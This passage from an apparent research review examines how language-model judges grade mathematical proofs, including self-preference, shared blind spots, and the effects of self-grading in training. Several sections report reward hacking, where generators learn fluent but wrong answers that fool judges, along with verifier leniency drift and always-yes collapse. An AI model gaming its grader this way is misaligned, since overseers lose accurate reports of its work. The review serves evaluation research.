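Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama were the two most generous judges, but none of the proofs came from models in their families, so their leniency cannot be family preference. Heavy notation may explain some of it. Both judges tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, with correlations of 0.17 for Qwen and 0.16 for Llama. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. The correlations are small and do not account for the possibility that better proofs contain more formulas.

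Leniency also depended on the subject. Qwen overrated combinatorics proofs by 0.30 on average and Llama by 0.36, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept proofs that skip routine steps, while these two judges require those steps. Such differences could be mistaken for family preference in a small study. If a judge is lenient in combinatorics and models from its own family happen to answer more combinatorics problems than other models do, its scores for its family will be too high. QEDBench avoids this because every model attempted every problem.

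Clearer instructions helped little. Gonzalez and colleagues had the judges regrade the proofs under a stricter marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency rate fell to 34.4 per cent and Llama's to 72.1 per cent. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67, though the experts had graded by the more permissive scheme. In some further runs, the judges wrote out their criticisms as well as a verdict, and they often passed proofs in which they had described serious flaws.

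The marking schemes could also have introduced family bias, since GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them. A scheme that reflects how one model would prove a theorem might favour proofs by models in the same family, whichever judge applies it. Experts revised the schemes repeatedly and gave full marks to complete proofs that used a different method. The regression cannot detect whatever remains of this bias, because it would raise every judge's scores for those proofs and be absorbed into the proof effect.

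### Grading one lab's own models

Developers also use automatic graders to compare their own models. Google DeepMind built ProofAutoGrader on Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade solutions to its IMO-ProofBench problems, and used it on 170 of its internal models. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human experts.

A correlation of 0.87 is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't show whether the grader favors its own family. All 170 models came from the grader's own lab, and a bonus that raised all their scores equally would leave the correlation unchanged.

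A uniform bonus would also leave the ranking of the internal models unchanged. A bonus that grew with a model's similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro would change the ranking and lower the correlation, but ordinary grading errors would lower the correlation too, and we can't separate the two effects from a single figure of 0.87.

If ProofAutoGrader gave every Gemini proof the same bonus, it would skew comparisons between DeepMind's models and those of other developers. DeepMind used human graders for that comparison on the harder half of the benchmark. They gave its gold-medal model 65.7 per cent and the best model from outside the Gemini family 23.3 per cent, so a bonus in ProofAutoGrader could not have widened that gap.

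## Do writer and grader miss the same errors?

In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38 per cent of the proofs that experts failed, and a preference for proofs from its own model family explains almost none of this. Another possible cause is that the writer and judge miss the same errors, which can happen even when the judge is impartial. Remedies for favouritism, such as hiding the author's name or rewording the proof, do not help with this because the error remains.

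### How the two roles come to share a blind spot

A group is finitely generated if every element is a product of elements from some finite set and their inverses. Suppose a model has learned that every subgroup of a finitely generated group is also finitely generated. This is true of commutative groups, which many textbook chapters assume at the outset, but false in general. The model uses the false lemma to shorten a proof, then accepts it when grading because it matches what the model learned. Grading in a fresh context doesn't remove the mistake, and another developer's model may have learned it from the same books.

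*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to research in economic theory with language-model agents, describes this danger in a workflow where OpenAI's Codex attacks each proposed result. A surviving result has withstood only the attacks Codex tried, and a flawed lemma that both the writer and Codex accept would go undetected.

Blind spots can also come from the steps that mathematicians leave out. If a verifier can recognize a step's conclusion as true without the proof, it may supply its own reason and never check the one given. The generator labels the step obvious, and the verifier accepts it for the same reason.

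A verifier can learn to miss the same errors as the models that checked its training data. Kong, Wu and colleagues (*AdvancedMathBench*, 2026) trained a verifier partly on about 1,200 flawed proofs that language models had repaired. Strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs, and those that passed went into the training data as sound proofs. If the checkers missed an error, the new verifier was trained to accept it.

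### Errors a model catches only in other people's text

*Self-Correction Bench* measures the other kind of blind spot, in which a model catches an error in outside text but misses the same error in its own. Han cites its main result, that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking their work.

A fresh context should remove much of this, because the verifier then reads the finished proof as outside text. An and colleagues tried a fresh context while developing QED, but the model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs and accepted bad ones, so they made the verification stage more independent. They give no error rates, so it is unclear how many errors it leaves uncaught.

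### Why rereading may not help

Suppose that half of all flaws are easy for a verifier, which misses each of them 20 per cent of the time, and that the other half are hard, with a miss rate of 95 per cent. One reading then misses

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 57.5 per cent of flaws.

Now let the verifier read each proof eight times and reject it if any reading raises an objection. If every flaw had the average miss rate of 57.5 per cent, all eight readings would miss 0.575⁸, or about 1 per cent. The actual figure is

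0.5 × 0.20⁸ + 0.5 × 0.95⁸ = 33 per cent.

The first reading catches most of the easy flaws, so hard ones make up 83 per cent of those that remain. The verifier misses 82 per cent of the remaining flaws on the second reading and 92 per cent of those still left on the third. It takes 77 readings to bring the undetected flaws below 1 per cent of the original number, whereas someone who assumed that the verifier missed the average share on every reading would expect to need nine. If the verifier always missed the hard flaws, the undetected share would never fall below 50 per cent.

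Han gives the general rule. Let α be the probability that the verifier misses a particular flaw on one reading, which varies from flaw to flaw, and let p be the share of proofs that are sound. If the verifier never rejects a sound proof, then after k readings

share of accepted proofs that are sound = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

Han considers a case where half the proofs are sound, the average miss rate is 30 per cent, and the correlation between two readings of the same flawed proof is 0.3, compared with 0.58 in the example with easy and hard flaws. After ten readings, 1.8 per cent of the accepted proofs are flawed. Assuming the readings were independent would give about six in a million, which is too low by a factor of 3,000.

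Flaws that the verifier always misses limit how reliable its verdicts can be, however many times it reads each proof. If half the proofs are sound and the verifier always misses the flaws in a tenth of the unsound ones, at most 91 per cent of the proofs it accepts will be sound.

Real verifiers also reject sound proofs, so extra readings can make the set of accepted proofs worse. Another reading helps only while the verifier accepts the remaining sound proofs more often than the remaining flawed ones. Some verifiers find a fault in almost any sound proof if they read it often enough, but accept a few flawed proofs every time. In one of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67 per cent of sound proofs and 30 per cent of flawed ones on a single reading. The first few readings improve the accepted set, but after enough readings it consists almost entirely of flawed proofs.

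### Eight readings of real proofs

Kong and colleagues use the rule from the calculation above, also with eight readings, and call it pessimistic verification. They tested it on 94 expert-labeled proofs that they had kept out of training.

| | One reading | Eight readings, all must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Balanced F1 (harmonic mean of the two) | 79.1 | 82.1 |

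Requiring all eight readings to accept a proof reduced the share of flawed proofs the verifier accepted from 23 per cent, with one reading, to 15 per cent. About two thirds of the flawed proofs accepted on one reading were therefore accepted on all eight. If the readings had been independent, each with a 23 per cent chance of accepting a flawed proof, practically none would have been accepted on all eight.

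The verifier is just as consistent on sound proofs. If each reading had an independent 81.4 per cent chance of accepting a sound proof, only 19 per cent of them would have passed all eight readings, but 79.4 per cent did. Because this verifier mostly repeats its verdict, pessimistic verification rejects few additional sound proofs and catches few extra flaws. The sample is small, though. If about half of the 94 proofs were flawed, pessimistic verification caught four more flawed proofs.

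Some of that gain may also come from objections to valid steps, because the test counted only the verdict. Kong and colleagues checked the reasons in a larger experiment, in which eleven models judged 888 proofs and another language model compared their explanations with expert notes on where each flawed proof failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6 per cent of the flawed proofs, but it both rejected the proof and correctly explained the flaw in only 55.8 per cent. Across the eleven models, requiring a correct explanation lowered the rate by an average of 12.3 points. A wrong objection still keeps a bad proof from the reader, but it leads a generator that revises its work to repair the wrong step.

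### A circular proof that seven judges missed

One problem in QEDBench concerns the field Q(√5), the numbers of the form a + b√5 with a and b rational. Part of the proof is to show that a structure-preserving map φ fixes every rational number. The usual argument is that φ sends 1 to 1, so by addition it fixes every whole number, and since n·φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, it also fixes every fraction.

In one sentence of its proof, OpenAI's o3-deep-research assumed φ(q) = q to show that φ(q) = q. The human expert called this a deep logical flaw and gave the proof 0.5 out of 1. All seven judges, each from a different model family, missed the circularity. Gonzalez and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that gave the proof full marks.

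The claim is true and standard in algebra courses, which may be why the judges passed the proof. A reader who knows the result can easily fill in a correct argument without noticing that the proof's own reason is wrong. This is more serious than a routine omission, because a verifier that accepts a wrong reason when it already knows the conclusion will be of little use on open problems, where nobody knows the conclusion.

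Two other cases are similar. In one, the problem asks for a proof that every cut in a graph (a set of edges that separates the graph's points into two parts) splits into minimal cuts. Several solutions assumed that the graph was finite, although the theorem also covers infinite graphs. The expert deducted points for this, but GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave full marks. GPT-5.2 Pro even listed the finite graph as part of a suitable framework.

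In the other case, a proof relied on a false bound for the number of connected subsets of a graph and also broke off early. GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude and Gemini all deducted points for the missing ending, but none mentioned the false bound, which the expert had identified as the main step. Their scores of 0.5 and 0.75 look reasonably strict, so anyone comparing only the scores would not see that the judges missed the central error.

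Gonzalez and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate disagreement, so the cases do not show how common such errors are. The judges also had to give a score before explaining it, so their explanations may justify the score after the fact. A verifier that reasons at length first might do better. Some of the judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, were well behind the best models even when the study appeared in February 2026.

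### Planted errors

Researchers cannot choose which errors judges will face when models write proofs freely. Ospanov and colleagues instead planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, damaging particular steps so that each solution would lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Logical gaps were the most common error (27 cases), followed by misapplied theorems (18), conceptual errors (12), computational slips (8) and incomplete justifications (6).

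They don't report a detection rate for each kind of error, but their case studies show two kinds that even a strong judge missed. The first is an early error that invalidates later steps. One flawed solution to the sixth problem, about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle, connects people to single cupcakes instead of to segments of the circle. Its later use of Hall's theorem, a result about matching, therefore proves nothing, and the experts gave the solution 0 of 7. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the wrong definition but gave full credit for the steps that depended on it. Its average grade over 16 attempts was 5.25.

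The second is a real error that looks like a typo. In a solution to the fifth problem, an index in a sum is off by one, which breaks the induction. The experts gave the solution 5 points, while Gemini gave it 7 in all 16 attempts. In one attempt, Gemini flagged the index but treated it as a typo.

Repeated grading did not help here either. Gemini gave the same grade in all 16 attempts on 38 of the 48 solutions. A majority vote matched the experts' grade 34.0 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 36.2 per cent for a single attempt. Ospanov and colleagues ran the judges at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random and explains part of the agreement between attempts.

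Changing the grading question worked better than asking the same one repeatedly. Ospanov and colleagues had Gemini write the best possible defence of each grade from 0 to 7, then judge which defences held up against the solution. Exact matches with the experts rose to 44.7 per cent, and the average overrating fell from about 1.4 points to 0.3. Since the weights were the same, Gemini could already detect some of the errors it had missed. However, the method also breaks ties in favour of the lower grade, so some of the improvement comes from stricter grading.

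The marking scheme seems to have made smaller models miss errors. Kimi-K2.5 gave one worthless solution to the cupcake problem full marks in all 16 attempts when it had the scheme and a reference solution. Without them, it averaged 0.69 and listed six major faults, starting with the graph. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that small models award points when they find the scheme's keywords, such as "Hall's theorem". They add that larger models trace an early error through the later steps, but Gemini 3 Pro failed to do this in the example above.

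Planted errors are a limited test of shared blind spots, because whoever plants an error knows that it is an error, so it can't be one of their own blind spots. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors, and the judges' grades agreed better with the reference grades on those solutions than on solutions with human-made errors. Claude made these errors on purpose, so this doesn't show that models are good at catching each other's mistakes. Han therefore recommends testing a verifier on the errors that its own generator makes. Two verdicts on each flawed proof are enough to estimate how strongly the readings are correlated.

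### Errors a model avoids but does not see

If a model missed the same errors when writing and grading, the flaws in its own proofs should resemble those it overlooks in others. Kong and colleagues sorted both sets of flaws by type for GPT-5.5. The table gives each type's share among the 94 of its own proofs that failed and among the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a judge.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5's own failed proofs | Flawed proofs GPT-5.5 accepted |
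|---|---|---|
| Strategy: wrong aim or misread problem | 43.6% | 9.8% |
| Assumption: unsupported premise or misapplied theorem | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning: unjustified leap, circular argument, false claim | 27.7% | 66.1% |
| Structure: incomplete argument or wrong reference | 2.1% | 22.3% |
| Other | 13.8% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ greatly. GPT-5.5 rarely left its own arguments incomplete, yet it accepted 25 benchmark proofs that had structural errors. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that avoids an error when writing may still miss it when reading.

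The table is weaker evidence against shared blind spots than it looks. Several models wrote the benchmark's proofs, and a kind of error can dominate the second column because it is common in those proofs. Kong and colleagues do not report how many of the flawed proofs contained each kind of error. The categories are also too broad to settle the question, because a model could write few false lemmas and still accept every one it writes.

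Across eleven models tested on 31 doctoral-level problems, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting flawed proofs for the right reason (rank correlation 0.78) but somewhat worse at accepting sound ones (−0.49). The first result supports the view that avoiding and finding errors draw on related abilities, an idea central to the case for training one model to both write and grade proofs.

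### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

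Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and nearly 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people answering independently would agree more often than chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected this similarity to grading. Their measure corrects for the agreement that two models would show just by being accurate:

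similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this held after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers right, and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. In the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent. A judge with no preference for similar models would produce this pattern if it marked as right any wrong answer it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the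 models improve.

Neither study used proofs, and the models are old. Ospanov and colleagues' planted errors provide a more recent check. When 14 judges graded the 48 solutions without a marking scheme, their scores correlated on average at 0.39 with the experts' scores and 0.44 with each other's. If the judges' errors were independent, their scores should have correlated with each other at only about 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.15. The higher correlation suggests that they make similar mistakes, although several of the 14 are versions of the same model, which raises the average.

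### Which blind spots belong to one model and which to all

Some models miss errors that others catch. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs and the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251, so GPT-5.5 caught at least 139 that the smaller model missed. Kimi-K2.5's trouble with marking schemes also seems specific to that model, since it found the faults when the scheme was removed.

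All seven QEDBench judges also accepted a circular argument for a well-known fact, and nearly all accepted proofs that covered only finite graphs. In both cases the text reads like a standard proof. The circular argument fails because of how its steps depend on each other, and the finite-graph proofs fail because they don't match the exact wording of the theorem. These judges predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

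Audits of unanimous verdicts suggest that such cases are not rare. To label proofs for training a verifier, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had DeepSeek-R1 judge each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each. They kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, each with the same problem source, prompting method and generator.

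Yang and colleagues discarded 12 of the 30 groups because people disagreed with more than a tenth of the unanimous verdicts they checked in each. In the other 18, people agreed with 94.3 per cent of the verdicts on average. The judges' shared errors may have included rejecting sound proofs as well as accepting flawed ones. Although the judges came from three developers, for certain kinds of proof their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right.

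*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulates a more favourable case, in which four verifiers have entirely independent blind spots and any one of them can reject an answer. The share of blind-spot errors that got through fell from 76 to 40 per cent. Real models share some of their blind spots, so using four of them should reduce missed errors by less.

How often two models miss the same errors can be calculated from the flawed proofs that both accept. Kong and colleagues' 888 proofs are well suited to this calculation because eleven judges gave a verdict on each one.

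## What a shared grader rewards during training

Errors that the generator and grader both miss do the most harm when the grade is a training reward, because the generator learns to write more of whatever earned the grade. A wrong grade in a published comparison misleads readers but doesn't change the generator. The damage in training depends less on the size of the bias than on whether it varies among the generator's own proofs.

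### What subtracting the average removes

A constant own-work bonus cancels in GRPO training, because only score differences within a group count. Splitting a score into its parts shows what does not cancel. If the generator's weights also do the grading, the score of proof i is roughly

scoreᵢ = qualityᵢ + leniency + own-work bonus + tasteᵢ + missed errorsᵢ

*Taste* is the extra credit a proof gets for phrasing that the verifier finds familiar. *Missed errors* is the credit it keeps because the verifier overlooked a flaw. Subtracting the group's average score removes leniency and the own-work bonus and leaves

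scoreᵢ − average score = (qualityᵢ − average quality) + (tasteᵢ − average taste) + (missed errorsᵢ − average missed errors)

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which adding a constant does not change either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, subtract the average but skip the division, because it would weight questions depending on their difficulty. The constants drop out in both versions. If the pairing depends only on which answer scored higher, they also drop out of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse.

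The table applies this to four proofs marked out of seven.

| Proof | True points | Score with taste and missed errors | Score with a bonus of 0.5 as well | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | +1.6 |
| Half finished, plainly written | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.4 |
| Half finished, in familiar phrasing | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | +0.1 |
| Worthless, with an error the verifier misses | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.4 |

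The own-work bonus does not change the last column, but training on the grader's scores would still discourage the plain half-proof more than the worthless proof. With accurate scores, the column would be +3, 0, 0 and −3.

The bonus cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount to every score, which it cannot do for a proof that already has full marks. Pass-or-fail rewards are a bigger exception, because the bonus then changes the reward only for proofs just below the pass mark, so some flawed proofs get the full reward while others get none. Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference in this form, as cases where GPT-5 judged that its own programs had passed tests they had failed.

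### A taste for typical text

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, considers an extreme form of the preference for familiar text. The model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer, which is the sum inside the perplexity formula. The highest-scoring proof is therefore the one the model was most likely to write. Earlier experiments found that this reward can outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks, which is plausible wherever a model's most probable answer is usually right.

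Rewarding a model for its most common answer is harmful when that answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if training rewards only the most frequent answer in each sample, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent, and various others the rest, training would lead it to give that wrong answer every time.

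Two proofs rarely match word for word, so matching proofs can't be counted the way matching final answers can. The nearest equivalent to a repeated answer is a favourite lemma or a habitual way of dismissing a step as routine. Some evidence suggests that proof verifiers respond to such habits. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that reinforcement learning improved verifiers on proof-level measures but did not improve their precision on problems with final answers. They conclude that current models often reward correct style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

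### When the worse style earns more

Missed errors can push training in the wrong direction even if the verifier has no taste for any style. Suppose a generator can write in two ways. Its careful proofs spell out each step and are sound 60 per cent of the time. Because the steps are all on the page, the verifier accepts only 10 per cent of the flawed ones. Its assertive proofs state the hard steps with confidence and move on. They are sound 40 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts half of the flawed ones. If it also accepts every sound proof, then

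share rewarded = share sound + (share flawed × false positive rate)

- Careful: 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.10) = 64 per cent
- Assertive: 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.50) = 70 per cent

Assertive proofs earn more reward on average, so each update makes them a little more common. If the generator came to write only assertive proofs, its pass rate would rise from 64 to 70 per cent, while the share of its proofs that are sound would fall from 60 to 40 per cent. Although the verifier here does not favour its own work, flawed proofs would make up 43 per cent of the accepted ones, up from 6 per cent.

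Training would favour the careful style if the verifier caught more than 60 per cent of the errors in assertive proofs, instead of 50. Within each style, training also rewards sound proofs over flawed ones, which counteracts the bias. The outcome depends on whether the model can change its style more easily than its mathematics, and early in training it probably can.

The formula simplifies one in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which also allows for sound answers that the judge rejects. It implies that the pass rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of flawed answers, so a generator that is right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points by deception. The possible gain is much larger on hard proof problems, where most attempts fail.

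### Experiments with checkable answers

Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen3-4B answered questions, judged its own answers without a key, and was trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Over two rounds its pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points.

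To check whether the pass rate had risen because the judge grew more lenient, Zhou had a fixed copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the copy's false positive rate rose from 65 to 89 per cent. Since the judge was the same, the answers had become more convincing. The later answers were shorter on average and cleanly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

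These figures come from an artificial setting, because Zhou held accuracy down by having the model answer without extended reasoning. When the models could reason at length, 76 to 88 per cent of answers were correct before training, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The effect was also inconsistent, and with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, pass rates were inflated in three of five runs.

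A generator can learn to inflate a judge's acceptance rate even when the two don't share weights. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against separate, frozen judges. In one pairing, the generator and judge were separate fine-tunes of the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 99 per cent of the generator's answers to held-out questions, up from 78, while the generator's accuracy fell from 61 to 43 per cent. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the same generator's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.

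The errors in accepted answers can be ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The generator worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a much larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, scored the answer 0.82 out of 1. Wang describes the wrong answers that judges accepted as fluent solutions, about as long as the rejected ones, so the generator had not found a trick phrase.

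### Making the grader answer first

In Zhou's experiments, the judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers after training, even when told to recompute the answer. When it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2 per cent. The weights were the same and the candidate remained visible, so the model could already find most of these errors but tended to accept what it read.

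Zhou then made this independence part of the reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and the candidate earned a reward only if the two answers matched. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented inflation but did not improve accuracy. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. Requiring a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to write its own solution first slightly increased its inflation on programming problems, because most of those solutions were wrong.

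Proofs are harder to handle this way, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common, so a mismatch doesn't indicate an error. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a marking scheme instead, but leaves this to future work. A judge that wrote its own scheme would still omit any condition it had never learned to check.

### Where a constant bonus still counts

Even if a grader's bonus for its own work cancels out within a training group, it still matters when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. DeepSeekMath-V2 makes such a comparison when it revises proofs. In the sequential version, Shao and colleagues let the generator revise a proof until it gave itself a perfect score or ran out of attempts. A model that grades itself too generously stops too early, and the procedure never compares its score with another grader's.

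Requiring a proof to pass many readings makes a bonus matter more when flaws are hard to see. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof on 97 per cent of readings, the proof has a 14 per cent chance (0.97⁶⁴) of passing 64 independent readings. If a bonus raises acceptance to 99 per cent, the chance rises to 53 per cent, nearly four times as high.

Automatic labels, such as those in DeepSeek's last training rounds, carry a verifier's bonus for its own line of models into later training. Suppose this bonus lets a fatally flawed proof through. The proof then becomes a training example labelled 1, and the next verifier gets full reward for scoring it 1 and none for scoring it 0. The group average does not correct this, because training compares each verdict with the label rather than with the scores of other proofs. DeepSeek's expert labels from earlier rounds and its meta-verifier limit the effect,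 but neither removes an error that goes unreported in every reading of the proof.

### Scores that rise during revision and selection

Revision can inflate a judge's scores even when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays for five rounds of editing. Human graders scored every version. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose.

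A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Sharing history therefore mattered more than sharing weights, which supports grading proofs in a fresh context. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as author and judge, so their experiment can't show how much the weights contributed.

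In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models revise their solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems and compared each self-assessment with the answer key. They found a similar rise in overestimation as the models revised. When translating from Yoruba, GPT-4 overrated its output by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale before revision and by 14.6 after ten rounds, while a human grader found no measurable improvement. The bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback.

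Part of this growth may come from the selection step, in which Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. When scores contain errors, a high-scoring text is more likely to have been overrated, and keeping the higher-scoring version each time accumulates such errors. A constant bonus for the model's own work cannot cause the growth, because it applies to both versions.

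Picking the best of several attempts has the same weakness. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and select the one it judged best. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16, while the share of selected programs that worked hardly changed. Proof systems that generate dozens of candidates and submit the highest scorer run the same risk, though a stronger verifier should reduce it.

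### How a shared standard can move

A fixed grader may make errors, but they stay the same throughout training. When the writer and grader share weights, each update to the writer also changes the grader. For example, Moshkov and colleagues' model became a much stricter grader after training that rewarded only writing, though a separate judge supplied the reward.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's grading standard may loosen when its own verdicts are the reward. Grading more leniently raises the reward just as writing better answers does, and ordinary training does not favor the better answers. The end point is a verifier that accepts every answer, which the paper calls always-yes collapse.

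Researchers tested self-grading during training with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on instructions that a program can check. The unprotected version graded its own answers against checklists, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps. A verifier that accepts every answer gives no training signal, so the damage probably came from updates made before it reached that point, while its verdicts still varied.

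The reward alone cannot show such a drift, because a rise in the average score from 0.4 to 0.7 could come from better proofs or a lower standard. Regrading a fixed set of old answers with each new checkpoint separates the two, since those answers do not change. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a test like this on Llama 3 8B, which wrote answers, scored them out of 5, and judged which of its own judgments were better. After two rounds of training, its average score for the original model's answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. When it compared two judgments of the same answer, it chose the one that gave the higher score 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent after one round.

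This kind of uniform drift cancels out in the group average until scores cluster near the maximum. The Llama judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers, and these fractional scores still separated good answers from mediocre ones somewhat.

What a grader is checked against therefore matters as much as whether it is checked at all. *URPO* (2025) trains one model to both answer and score, and rewards its scoring by how well its ranking of several answers matches expert preferences. This doesn't stop the model from scoring too generously, since adding a point to every answer's score leaves the ranking and the reward unchanged. DeepSeek's verifier reward depends on the distance from an expert score, so general leniency lowers it. Proof systems that accept or reject against a fixed mark need this second kind of check.

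### Whether better writing improves grading

A model that grades its own answers may become a better grader during training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B to answer requests and to score answers, starting from human-ranked examples. In each later round, the model scored four of its own answers to every prompt and learned by DPO from the best and worst. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 per cent, though it received no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a kind of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging.

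The model also wrote better answers, according to both GPT-4 and blind human comparisons. But the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the three versions, and judges tend to favour long answers. Gains were smallest in the skills that proofs require. On a 10-point test, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to their starting prompts, which contained little reasoning.

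*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added training for the judge and a rule against long answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. Self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5 per cent. The scores the model gave as judge drifted upwards over the same period, so a drifting standard does not always stop progress. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved in early rounds but not in later ones, and mathematics performance again improved only slightly.

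Joint training also lets the verifier practise on the errors the generator currently makes. *V1* (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare its own solutions. On every benchmark, a version that practised on its current solutions beat one that practised on solutions collected before training. Separate models can have the same advantage. In *RL Tango* (2025), the generator and verifier have their own weights and train in alternation, so the verifier can adapt to the generator's current errors without being changed by the generator's updates.

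### Shared and separate weights compared

No published experiment appears to compare shared and separate weights in otherwise identical training on proofs. The closest experiment on mathematics is by Rentschler and Roberts, who trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K using its own answer to "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. The grader was the model itself as it changed in one version, and a copy frozen at the start in another. The two versions gave similar results. With the changing grader, accuracy rose from about 30 to more than 90 per cent, nearly matching training with the answer key.

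Rentschler and Roberts then trained the self-grading version for much longer. Accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the grader the true answer in 10 per cent of its prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1 per cent worked nearly as well. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with frozen graders from two other model families, though they report no equally long run with the frozen Qwen copy. So sharing weights may not have caused the collapse, and a short run can end before it appears.

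Dash and colleagues' results on IFEval allow a rougher comparison. All runs started from the same model, at 73.9 per cent.

| Grader | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, no protection | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Shared weights with labelled examples and a penalty for leniency | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.4% |
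| The same separate model | 500 | 84.2% |

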